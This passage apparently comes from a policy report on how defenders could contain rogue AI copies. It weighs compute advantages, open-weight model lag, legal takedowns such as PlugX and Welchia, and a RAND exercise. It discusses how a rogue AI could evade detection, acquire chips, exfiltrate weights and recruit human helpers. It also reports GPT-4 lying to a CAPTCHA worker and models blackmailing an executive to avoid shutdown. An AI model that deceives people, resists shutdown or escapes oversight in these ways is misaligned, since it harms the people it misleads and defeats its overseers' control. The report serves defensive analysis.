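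During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how a side's strength in battle should depend on its numbers. Let N be the number of units on one side and q how effective each unit is at destroying enemy units. Lanchester's square law, which applies when every unit can attack any enemy unit, gives a side's strength as q × N². N is squared because a larger side both does more damage and spreads the damage it receives over more units. If units fight one at a time, as they might in a narrow mountain pass, the linear law applies and strength is q × N.

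A tenfold advantage in numbers can therefore offset a 100-fold deficit in effectiveness under the square law, but only a tenfold deficit under the linear law. Suppose 1,000 defenders face 100 rogue copies, each 50 times as effective as a defender. Under the square law, the defenders have a strength of 1,000,000 against 500,000 and win with about 700 left. Under the linear law, they have a strength of 1,000 against 5,000 and lose, with 80 rogue copies left.

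By the same arithmetic, if rules halve each defender's effectiveness, the agency needs about 1.4 times as many defenders under the square law and twice as many under the linear law. If the rules reduce each defender's effectiveness by 90 percent, it needs about three times as many under the square law and ten times as many under the linear law. Under either law, a side that outnumbers an equally capable opponent 1,000 to 1 could follow very strict rules and still win.

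Neither law is likely to describe software well. A rogue AI can restart a deleted copy from a backup, and a single patch can block every copy at once, so the two sides wouldn't wear each other down as armies do. The laws are still a useful warning against counting defenders without considering where they can fight. A thousand defenders that all examine the same attack and share what they find might gain something like the square law's advantage. But if each has to guard a different server, a rogue AI that attacks one server faces only one defender.

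### When size becomes a liability

Size can even make the defenders' position worse, because more servers give a rogue AI more places to break in. Let n be the number of targets and p the chance that the rogue AI breaches any one of them. If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 1,000 targets has a 0.1 percent chance of being breached, the chance that at least one is breached is 63 percent. With 10,000 targets, a breach is almost certain. To bring the chance for 1,000 targets below 5 percent, the defenders would have to cut each target's chance of being breached to about a twentieth of what it was.

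*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) gives a similar example about methods of attack. A superior defensive AI finds and blocks a million methods or flaws, while an inferior attacker finds only a thousand. The attacker still gets in if one of its thousand is missing from the defender's million. If the defender has blocked 99.9 percent of the methods the attacker might find, the chance that at least one gets through is again 63 percent. But Lohn points out that a superior AI might find everything an inferior one does. The attacker would then have to be at least as capable as the defender to succeed, and the defender's lead would be worth a great deal.

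Defenders can improve these odds without attacking anyone. Suppose each target has three layers of security and each layer lets through one attack in ten, which gives a 0.1 percent chance of breach. Adding a fourth such layer to every target would reduce the chance of at least one breach among the 1,000 targets from 63 percent to under 10 percent.

As Lohn observes, an attacker that makes more attempts against many targets is also more likely to be discovered, and defenders can quickly share what they learn. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success and a 1 percent chance of exposing the attacker and ending the whole campaign. The attacker then has only about a 9 percent chance of succeeding before it is stopped. A rogue population might survive the exposure of one copy, so the benefit could be smaller in practice. Still, 1,000 targets are much safer if they share warnings.

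These calculations assume that the targets fail independently. If they all run the same software, one flaw can expose them all. The chance of at least one breach might then be much lower, but the first breach could be catastrophic. Lohn cites Heartbleed and Log4j, flaws in widely used software that left large parts of the internet vulnerable at once.

Extra members help the defenders when they add force or information at the place under attack, but hurt when each adds another way in and one breach is enough for the rogue AI to do what it wants. A single hospital could both help and hurt, since its security team might spot an attack early but its old equipment might let the attacker in. Defenders can reduce the risk by making sure that no single breach gives a rogue AI much power.

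### When both sides spend more

The absolute size of each side's resources may matter as well as the ratio between them, which is how this report has measured the defenders' lead so far. A contest between 10 units and 1 may go differently from one between 10,000 and 1,000. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) imagine a country that builds a wall along its border. A wall along half the border does little good, since an invader can go around it, but twice the spending closes the gap.

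They apply the same idea to zero days, which are software flaws that the developers and users don't know about. Let N be the number of flaws in a system, A the attacker's effort and D the defender's. They measure effort so that one unit finds one flaw on average. If neither side's effort exceeds N, the expected number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses is

S = A × (N − D) / N

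Suppose there are 100 flaws. If both sides spend 10 units, the attacker gets 9 usable flaws. If both spend 50, the attacker gets 25, because it searches more and the defender still misses half. But if both spend 90, the attacker gets only 9 again, and at 100 it gets none. More spending by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

A defender with a tenfold lead does much better throughout. The attacker's best result is then 2.5 usable flaws, when it uses 5 units of effort and the defender uses 50. Once the attacker uses 10 units and the defender 100, no usable flaws remain. But if the law stops the defender from searching software it doesn't own, and this cuts its effort from 100 units to 50, an attacker using 10 units goes from no usable flaws to five.

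Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the software gains no new flaws during the contest and that the two sides search independently. The first assumption favors defenders, who in practice would have to find flaws faster than programmers add them. The second favors attackers, because similar AI tools may find the same flaws, leaving fewer that only the attacker knows about. Garfinkel and Dafoe also treat a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, although many organizations are slow to install patches.

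The pattern holds only if a fully defended point is almost impossible to breach, defenders can eventually cover every point, and safety at every point means safety overall. There must also be gaps for the attacker to exploit before the defenders finish. Missile defense probably fails to meet these conditions, because interceptors sometimes miss and too many of them would get in one another's way. If two interceptors chase each missile and each has a 90 percent chance of hitting it, 1 percent of missiles get through, so the expected number rises from one in an attack of 100 missiles to 100 in an attack of 10,000. Sending four interceptors after each missile in the larger attack would bring that number back down to one, so the lead the defenders need grows with the size of the attack, but slowly.

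A defender against rogue AI would therefore like to know whether more computing power will let it cover everything or just lead to a larger contest with the same proportion of failures. If it will be able to cover everything, it may need less of a lead over time. Before then, it could still face a dangerous period when better tools have made attackers stronger and defenders have not yet closed the gaps.

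### Tools that can only defend

An expensive defense does not have to resemble an attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who founded the theory of the offense-defense balance in the 1970s, asked both whether attackers have the advantage and whether people can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Fortifications can stop an army but can't be used to invade. Russia built its railways with a wider gauge than its neighbors', which made it harder for an invader to bring in supplies by train. Tanks are more ambiguous, since a country can use them to invade or to cut off an invasion.

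Jervis studied states that only want to be safe but frighten one another by arming. If they can buy weapons that are useful only for defense, each can protect itself without threatening the others. This reasoning applies poorly to a rogue AI, which may attack however peaceful its opponent's tools look. But a defender with purely defensive tools is still less dangerous to the people it protects if a rogue AI captures it.

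The pressure to imitate attackers depends on the answers to both questions. It is greatest when attackers have the advantage and the same tools serve for attack and defense, because defenders then have to build powerful attack tools to keep up. If attackers have the advantage but the tools are different, defense takes a lot of resources and defenders may be tempted to strike first, but copying the attacker's tools still won't protect the attacker's targets. If defense has the advantage, a restrained defender can do well even with tools that could also attack, since it doesn't need to use them that way.

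In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders use some of the same tools. Lohn notes that both search for vulnerabilities, and that defenders break into their own systems to test them. But requiring a second form of identification at login and rewriting code in a language that prevents common memory errors are purely defensive. Inserting flaws into someone's code doesn't help defenders. The overlap grows when defenders enter attackers' networks to disrupt them, which specialists call "defending forward." Defenders therefore have some choice about how much they resemble attackers.

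### Software and disease

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that the same AI system can favor attackers in one domain and defenders in another. They also think attackers often have the easier task, because exploiting one existing weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything.

Lohn examined nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do, and concluded that AI will help each side in some ways. One advantage for defenders is that they can run powerful models on their own hardware. An attacker inside someone else's network has to use a small model or send data to a remote one, and either could expose the attacker. This advantage disappears when the attacker searches for flaws in open-source software, because it can do that on its own machines.

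Lohn suggests that the balance could change direction more than once. Reliable AI defenders might first harden most systems against attackers of similar ability. Expert-level attackers might then overcome expert-level defenders, since specialists commonly believe that the best attackers can eventually breach any target. Finally, superhuman defenders might build systems that even superhuman attackers struggle to enter. If the balance does shift this way, a lead large enough to offset the disadvantages of restraint at one stage might be too small at the next.

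Biological defense is harder to complete. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work, but one of their conditions, that defenders can eventually cover every point, looks difficult to meet. A developer can send a patch to millions of computers in a day, but nobody can protect millions of people from infection that quickly. Buterin's estimated 18-fold cut in transmission applies only where the measures behind it are in place.

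Even measures that greatly reduce transmission can fail to stop an epidemic if they cover too few of the situations in which people infect one another. Suppose each person infected with an engineered virus would normally infect six others. The epidemic shrinks if that number falls below one, much as a population of rogue AIs shrinks if each copy makes fewer than one new copy before a defender removes it. Measures that cut transmission 18-fold everywhere would bring the number down to about 0.33. But if they cover only half of the situations, each infected person still infects about three others, and the epidemic grows. The measures would have to cover about 88 percent of the situations to stop it.

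Attackers may have a larger advantage in biology than in software, at least until defenders have built most of the filters, sensors and vaccine factories they need. That gives defenders no reason to release viruses of their own, but governments would need to spend heavily on these protections and have most of them in place before an attack began.

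## Do defenders have more computing power, and will they keep it?

Vermeer's hope for a constrained hunter/killer AI depended on defenders having far more computing power (compute) than the rogue AI. Companies and governments do have much more compute than a rogue AI is likely to get. But they use most of it for other things, and AI of any given ability gets cheaper every year.

### What a defender can do with more compute

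An agency with more compute can run more copies of its defender, so it can watch more servers and shut down more rogue copies a day. It can also search more software for flaws, which in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model eventually leaves an attacker with no flaws to exploit.

Each copy can also reason for longer, which helps up to a point. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a test by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, kept up with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the skill for the next step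 or the ability to sustain a long plan. Either way, letting it think for longer would probably not have helped much.

A defender that stalls like this needs a better model. Training one takes a large cluster of closely connected chips running for weeks or months. A big company can build such a cluster, but a rogue AI scattered across thousands of machines would struggle to assemble one. The rogue AI can still download a better open-weight model whenever someone releases one.

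### The size of the gap

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many AI agents the world's chips could soon run. They based this on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory for 2025 through 2027, because its supply limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Those chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once on today's most capable models. Working nonstop, the agents would put in as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, which implies about 33 million to 170 million agents, since a week has 4.2 times as many hours as a 40-hour working week. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents. Delays in building data centers could postpone this.

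Nobody knows how large a rogue population would become. Suppose it has 10,000 copies of a model that needs as much compute as the best legitimate ones. Even at the low end of the estimate, legitimate operators could run 3,300 agents for every rogue copy. That would be enough to make up for very strict rules on defenders in most contests where having more agents helps.

Defenders would get only part of this capacity, though. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, so few of these chips are likely to be idle. If 1 percent of legitimate capacity goes to fighting rogue AI, the advantage falls from 3,300 to 1 to 33 to 1. That advantage disappears if the rogue population reaches 330,000. A population that doubled every week would reach that size in about five weeks if it could find the chips and nobody removed any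 copies. In an emergency, companies could switch more of their chips to defense, but they would have to turn away paying customers.

Legitimate capacity is also growing quickly. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew much faster than raw computing speed, which increased 2.6-fold. To keep the same share, a rogue population would have to double about every five and a half months. That would be hard for one that depends on old, stolen machines, but easy for one that doubles every week. Growth in legitimate compute therefore mainly helps defenders who are already limiting a rogue population's growth.

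Most of the chips are also in a few places. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. The American and Chinese governments could therefore do a great deal to control who uses that compute.

### Surviving with much less

A rogue AI doesn't have to match its opponents' compute to survive. States have found insurgents and criminal hacking networks very hard to eliminate, despite having vastly more money and people. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, analyzed rogue replication in 2024 and found no decisive barrier to a large population of rogue AIs.

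This argument doesn't depend on a rogue AI becoming a serious rival for the world's chips. Governments and companies could probably shut it out of most of the supply, and its position would get worse as they guarded newer and better chips more carefully. It might never control even 5 percent of the total. An AI that merely survives may also be unable to do catastrophic harm, which would probably take many more resources or much greater abilities. So the argument is mainly a reason to doubt that defenders can eliminate rogue AI, though they might still contain it.

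Even to survive, a rogue AI would have to set up servers, coordinate its copies, find money and chips, avoid detection and adapt to defenders' responses, all at once. Researchers use the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent" for a system that could do all this while attacking well-defended networks for weeks or months without human help. Such a system would be at least as capable as a criminal group that can put ten experienced hackers and up to $1 million into a single operation.

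A simple extrapolation of trends up to early 2026 gives 2028 to 2030 as a reasonable guess for when such agents become feasible. They may arrive sooner, because in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has observed since it began testing in 2023.

At the developer's advertised price, running GLM-5.2 through 100 million tokens costs an estimated $46, so a million dollars would pay for about 22,000 such attempts. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $1.19 a run, it would pay for about 840,000. Many of these attempts would fail, but a rogue AI that needs to get into only one of many targets can tolerate many failures.

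### Keeping chips away from rogue AI

Governments could make chips harder for a rogue AI to get. For example, they could require manufacturers to register who buys each data-center chip, and require the chips to report roughly where they are. Inspectors could then look for chips that had gone missing or turned up somewhere unexpected.

Some chips would still get through. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. A rogue AI would have to hire people to smuggle chips for it, and any of them could report it or be careless. But it might not need data-center chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the performance of the best models within a year (*Open-weight models*). A rogue AI spread across home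 gaming computers might therefore be only about a year behind, and no register of data-center chips would reveal it.

Cloud companies can also check their customers' identities, as banks do. In the running example, the agent rented its first extra server with its employer's money, and a check on who was really placing the order might have stopped it. Later copies could use stolen identities or pay someone to open accounts. They could also split a large order into many small ones, which would be slower and more expensive. These checks would work best against a rogue AI seeking a large cluster to train a better model, because such an order is hard to disguise. They wouldn't stop it from using servers it had broken into.

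### A head start for defenders

Developers can also give defenders the strongest models first. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. The company released it only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. OpenAI's Daybreak program has a similar purpose, according to *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026).

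This is a good use of a temporary lead, because the flaws developers fix stay fixed after attackers get an equally good model. The lead was short, however. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues count it among the models with similar abilities. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so they have an interest in this comparison. But nobody can take the model back now that people have downloaded it.

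Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, had already argued in June that strong hacking abilities could no longer be limited to benign users. He was probably right about the long run, but a few months of exclusive access can be valuable if defenders use them to fix software.

Defenders also have to get fixes to users, and publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Ament and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could use fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. A head start in finding flaws therefore helps a hospital much less if it takes months to install updates.

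### How far behind are open-weight models?

A rogue AI that runs on an open-weight model is limited by how good those models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the score of each leading open-weight model and finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

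Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights became public on November 4. Because a released model's score stays the same, the lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model, and then it drops suddenly. A defender planning around a three-month lead could therefore lose much of it overnight.

This pattern has lasted for a while. Epoch AI put the average lag at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

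Open-weight models seem to be further behind in hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models in October 2026 on an index of cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that this put it between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). It was still slightly below Mythos Preview (165), and the best closed models had reached 171. Some scores came from only a few tests.

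AISI found a lag of four to seven months in the summer of 2026, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks that test particular skills. It was nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks on whole networks, although AISI considers that result weaker evidence because it is based on fewer tests. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so none of these results show how the models would do in a real contest.

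If these figures are roughly right, a rogue AI that relied on open-weight models would be a few months behind the best defenders but could still be ahead of many ordinary ones. A regional hospital that replaces its security software every two years will often be running something older than the model attacking it. The lead held by organizations with the newest models protects others only if those organizations share their fixes and warnings or do the defending themselves.

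The lag in public models may also understate the lead because, as Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A developer could use such a model to help an agency months before selling it to anyone.

### Why cheaper AI helps a rogue population survive

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a hard science exam fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years later.

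Cheaper AI could make it easier for a rogue AI to support itself, even though defenders can buy the same AI. Defenders with 1,000 times the rogue AI's budget can still run 1,000 times as many copies. But the rogue AI needs some minimum ability to survive, such as being able to break into servers or earn enough to rent them. Suppose that running a population with this ability costs $1 million a year now. If the cost falls 13-fold each year, it will be about $77,000 after one year and $6,000 after two. Many more stolen accounts and small frauds could then sustain such a population, and defenders would have to find much smaller populations.

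The same arithmetic shows how long an ability can remain too expensive for a rogue AI. If an attack costs 1,000 times what a rogue AI can pay, and the cost falls 13-fold every year, the AI could afford it in about two years and eight months. This is a serious problem if the attack works whatever the defenders do, but much less of one if they have used the time to fix the weakness it exploits.

These prices are an imperfect guide to what a rogue AI would need. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a new level of performance until competition drives the price down. Lower profit margins don't help a rogue AI running on stolen machines, which gains only if a model of the same ability needs less hardware. Still, prices for hacking tasks have dropped too. Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro came out only five months apart and had similar results on the short tasks, but AISI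 found that on tasks both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

Cheaper AI can also make human approval relatively more expensive. One commenter on Roodman and Bye's article points out that real work includes the cost of paying a person to check and approve the results, and expects this cost to fall much more slowly than the cost of AI. Suppose an agency spends $10 on compute and $10 on a duty officer's time to remove each rogue copy. A year later, the compute costs 77 cents but the officer's time still costs $10, so the agency can remove fewer than twice as many copies for the same money. The rogue AI, which pays no officer, can run 13 times as many. The agency would then be under more pressure to drop the approval step, even though both sides had the same cheap AI. Advance permission from the machines' owners would relieve much of that pressure.

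### When the rogue AI starts inside a developer

All these advantages depend on the rogue AI starting outside the leading AI companies. If it starts inside one, it may have that company's best unreleased model and run on the same chips as the defenders. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside leading companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running through a determined effort to shut it down.

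Suppose a company runs a million agents, and 10,000 of them are secretly working for themselves. The company has 99 other agents for every rogue one. But if it uses only 1 percent of its agents to monitor the others, there are as many rogue agents as monitors. Every chip the rogue agents take also leaves the company with less computing power, whereas a rogue AI on a stranger's server doesn't directly reduce the defenders' computing power.

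The company has a different advantage here, because it owns the machines. It can use records that the agents can't change to compare what each chip is doing with the work employees have approved. If it finds something wrong, it can cut the power without breaking into anyone's computer or sending copies of a defender after the rogue agents. But cutting the power might interrupt a service that millions of customers use, so managers could hesitate, especially if they weren't sure anything was wrong.

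The company also has to decide which model should do the monitoring. Copies of its best model would be as capable as the rogue agents, but they might share whatever flaw made those agents go rogue. An older model may be easier to trust, but it may also be easier to fool. Running more copies of either model would not fully solve the problem, because copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes.

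If a rogue agent got a copy of its weights out, it would have to find chips like any other rogue AI, but it would start with no lag. By Raschka's measure, it would be about three months ahead of the best open-weight model if it ran on the best public model, and further ahead if it ran on a stronger private one. Developers could regain their lead with their next model, provided the rogue AI didn't get that too. Stopping the first copy is probably much easier than hunting down later ones. A leading model's weights are very large, so a company that strictly limits how much data can leave its servers has a chance to notice the theft in progress.

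## Can legal authority and human cooperation replace imitation?

Once a rogue AI copies its weights out of the company that trained it, its copies run on other people's machines. The company can't shut those machines off, so defenders need either the owners' help or legal authority to act without it. If they can get either quickly enough, they have much less reason to break into the machines as the rogue AI does.

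### What a lawful defender can do openly

A government can order a cloud company to close an account, and the company will usually comply because it has offices, staff and money within the government's reach. But government orders can also affect more people than they target. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes a US export-control directive that required Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, which in effect disabled them for every customer. This would have stopped any rogue agent that depended on either model, along with any legitimate service that did.

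Courts can let police seize servers and freeze stolen funds, so that a rogue AI can't pay for computing. Police can also enter a building and unplug a machine, which works however clever its software is. Some of these powers have worked against opponents who fought back. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* describes how the FBI disrupted a network of more than 200,000 hijacked consumer devices under one controller (a botnet), even though the hackers tried to stop it.

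Other advantages depend on trust. A company that detects an attack can warn others and call the police, as Hugging Face did after its breach. A software maker can ask millions of people to install a fix. A rogue AI would usually have to lie to get this kind of help from strangers.

A rogue AI might succeed in getting a defender's servers shut off by forging an emergency order. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that hackers posing as police had used forged emergency requests to obtain customer data from Apple and Meta. The faster companies obey emergency orders, the less time they have to check them, so governments would need a quick way to prove that an order is genuine.

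### Welchia, the worm that removed a worm

In August 2003, a worm called Blaster was spreading between Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had already patched. Within days a second worm, Welchia, appeared, and its unknown author seems to have meant it as a cure. *Symantec security response upgrades W32.Welchia.Worm to level four threat* (2003), a statement from the security company Symantec published by ITWeb, explains how it worked. Welchia got in through the same flaw as Blaster or through another in Microsoft's web-server software. It deleted Blaster's program file, tried to download and install Microsoft's patch, and restarted the computer. It found new targets by sending pings, short messages that check whether a machine is active.

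Those pings caused much of the trouble. Symantec reported that they were swamping large companies' internal networks and hindering staff who were trying to remove Blaster. CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl* reported that Air Canada passengers in Vancouver had to check in by hand, and that the worm affected hundreds if not thousands of state computers in Kentucky. The computer scientist Nicholas Weaver cited a report that three quarters of a US Navy and Marine Corps network had become unusable. Weaver (2003), in *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, thought this should be the "final nail in the coffin" for the idea of defensive worms.

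The disruption went on for weeks. In September, Welchia got into the State Department's unclassified network, and officials took a visa-screening database offline from noon to 9 p.m. as a precaution. According to IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus*, the worm never infected the database, but consular officers couldn't issue visas until it was back online.

Welchia's author set one limit by programming the worm to delete itself on January 1, 2004, or after 120 days if that came sooner. This didn't help the passengers in Vancouver, and the author had no evident way to recall the worm earlier. Welchia's aim was nearly the opposite of Blaster's, but it caused harm because it entered computers through the same vulnerability and spread by itself in the same way.

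### PlugX and the nine warrants

PlugX is malware used for spying. In 2020 the hacking group Mustang Panda, which the US government links to China, made it able to spread through USB drives. Infected computers contacted a fixed internet address for commands, and in September 2023 the French security company Sekoia acquired that address for $7. The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries* reports that more than 2.5 million addresses contacted it over the next six months.

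Sekoia found that it could send the PlugX malware a command to delete itself, but held back because cleaning strangers' computers might be illegal. It left the decision to each country's authorities and built a website where officials could choose which of their country's networks to clean. In *Unplugging PlugX* (2024), Aimé and Meslay of Sekoia call this "sovereign disinfection". The Paris prosecutor's office announced that the French operation had begun on July 18, 2024, according to The Hacker News (2024).

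In the United States, the FBI needed a judge's permission. A federal rule lets a judge in one district authorize remote searches of hacked computers in five or more districts, so the FBI didn't need a separate warrant for each machine. An agent set out the plan in the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*:

1. An infected computer contacts the server, which French police now control.
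2. The server asks for the computer's internet address, to check that it is in the United States.
3. The server sends the malware's own "self-delete" command.
4. The malware deletes its files and the settings that restart it, stops running, and removes itself.

The FBI had tested the command and found that it didn't affect legitimate files. The warrant allowed no other changes to the computers and no copying of their owners' files. It lasted 14 days, after which the agents had to go back to court.

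They obtained nine consecutive warrants, the first on August 28, 2024. The last expired on January 3, 2025, and the Justice Department announced that month that the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks. The FBI waited until afterwards to notify owners, through their internet providers, because early publicity could have prompted the hackers to change the malware.

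The investigators used the malware's communication channel and delete command but not its ability to spread, which made the operation much safer than Welchia but also less thorough. Welchia tried to close the flaw it came through, whereas the same USB drive could reinfect a computer cleaned of PlugX. Sekoia had a more advanced method that could also clean connected drives, but the campaign mostly used the simpler command because it was less intrusive, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* explains.

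PlugX was easier to remove because it ran any command sent from an address that anyone could buy. A rogue AI wouldn't delete itself on request, and it could change how its copies communicate. The operation is good evidence that a court can supervise the cleaning of thousands of machines at once, but weak evidence that this would work against an enemy that adapts.

Vigilantes have gone further than Welchia. In 2017, a program called BrickerBot logged into poorly secured cameras, routers and similar devices and wiped their storage, often permanently. Its author claimed to be keeping them out of botnets. Wiping the devices stopped them from attacking anyone, but also made them useless to their owners.

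### Asking the owners first

A self-spreading cure could give device owners more say than Welchia did. In *Ethics in rotten apples*, Bonacina, Echegoyen and colleagues (2023) simulated a "white worm" that reaches a vulnerable device, asks the owner to update it, and waits. If the owner does nothing for long enough, the white worm starts spreading from the device and then installs the update by force. In the model, a malicious worm spreads through the same flaw at the same rate.

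When any device could reach any other, the white worm almost always destroyed the malicious one eventually. If owners responded quickly, they protected most of the devices themselves, and if they were slow, the white worm protected them by force. But if owners were very slow, the malicious worm could take over nearly the whole network first. In a network where a few devices had far more connections than the rest, the malicious worm kept more than 20 percent of devices even after the white worm had died out.

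Bonacina and colleagues conclude that either the owner or the white worm has to act very fast, so the worm can't wait long for the owner. This supports the pessimists if owners are slow. It also means that quick cooperation can achieve the same result as force, at least in a model where one update makes a device completely safe.

Owners are often slow to install patches. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* points out that WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that caused global disruption in 2017, used a flaw that Microsoft had patched months earlier. An AI worm that exploited new flaws within days of their publication would leave owners even less time. Automatic updates help because the owner agrees to them once, in advance. But many cheap devices cannot receive updates, which was one reason the Mirai botnet of 2016 was hard to fight, according to *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*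 (2024).

A permanent white botnet would carry the same risk of capture as the centralized defenses Buterin warns about. *AntibIoTic* (2017) proposes one to secure household devices, but acknowledges that breaking into them without consent is illegal in several countries and that someone could hijack the botnet. Its remedy is to publish the code so volunteers can improve it, which might make hijacking less likely but wouldn't rule it out.

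### Delay, borders and blame

Nearly a year passed between Sekoia's purchase and the first US warrant. A rogue population that doubled every week would have run out of vulnerable machines long before then. Mirai spread much faster than that, infecting 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours. If it started from one device, it doubled about every 75 minutes. To shrink a population growing at that rate, defenders would have to remove each copy within about 108 minutes on average.

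A legal delay does much more harm if it recurs for every copy than if it happens once. If a court takes two weeks to issue its first order and the population doubles weekly, defenders start with four times as many copies to remove, which is manageable if they acted early. If they then need a new order for each machine, and each takes two weeks, they can't contain the population. The PlugX warrants avoided this by covering, at any hour, every US computer that met a written description. A court could do something similar for rogue AI, but a description broad enough to stop an adaptive opponent from escaping it might also cover unaffected machines.

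A warrant also can't be enforced in another country without that country's help. In the PlugX campaign, 34 countries asked Sekoia for data on their infected networks, 22 showed interest in cleaning them, and ten did so. The campaign sent 59,475 removal commands to only 5,539 addresses. Sekoia, as quoted by The Hacker News, explained the small number by saying that the participating countries weren't the most infected and that some included only particular networks. Almost nobody wanted PlugX, and a government might be even less willing to help remove a rogue AI that brought it money or secrets.

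Governments also need to know whom to blame. The Chinese embassy denied any link to PlugX, according to Courthouse News' *DOJ discloses operation that wiped China-backed malware from thousands of US computers* (2025). Attribution is harder with AI agents, because an attack might come from a state, a criminal, a careless customer or no one. Csernatoni and Pawlak give the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where about 17,000 people controlled more than 1.5 million agent accounts. If one of those accounts attacked a hospital, a defender might take days to learn whether the owner had ordered the attack, but could disconnect the account in the meantime because that doesn't require knowing anyone's motives.

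### A rogue AI's human helpers

A rogue AI can get human help too. It could pay people to open accounts and plug in servers, or trick them into it. In a safety test before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the model asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. A rogue AI could also threaten people. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models from several companies access to a fictional firm's emails, and many of the models tried to blackmail an executive who was about to shut them down. Researchers set up both situations, so they are better evidence that models can do these things than of how often they would.

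People who help a rogue AI, willingly or not, would weaken some of the defenders' best advantages. Police can unplug a server, but someone with a key to the building can plug it back in. A convincing phone call might persuade a hospital that the agency's defender is the real attacker, and a threat to publish patient records might stop the hospital from reporting an infection. A court order helps in such cases because it lets the agency act without the owner's consent.

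But people can change sides. If each of 50 helpers has a 2 percent chance of going to the police in a given month, the chance that at least one does is about 64 percent. Governments can raise that chance by offering rewards, protection, and immunity to people who didn't know whom they were working for. The rogue AI could limit the damage by telling each helper very little. Someone who thinks they are setting up computers for an ordinary company might have no reason to call the police, and even if they did call, they might lead the police to only one server.

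### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

RAND's exercise gives some idea of how officials would use these powers. Smith and colleagues began running it in spring 2025. Across all runs, it had 50 participants, including serving officials, former deputy secretaries and policy analysts. Each run took two hours and had two turns.

In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and they don't communicate with anyone.

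In the first turn, participants' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a conflict around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, so they looked for steps that made sense either way, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised. They also wanted a back channel to China, set up before any crisis.

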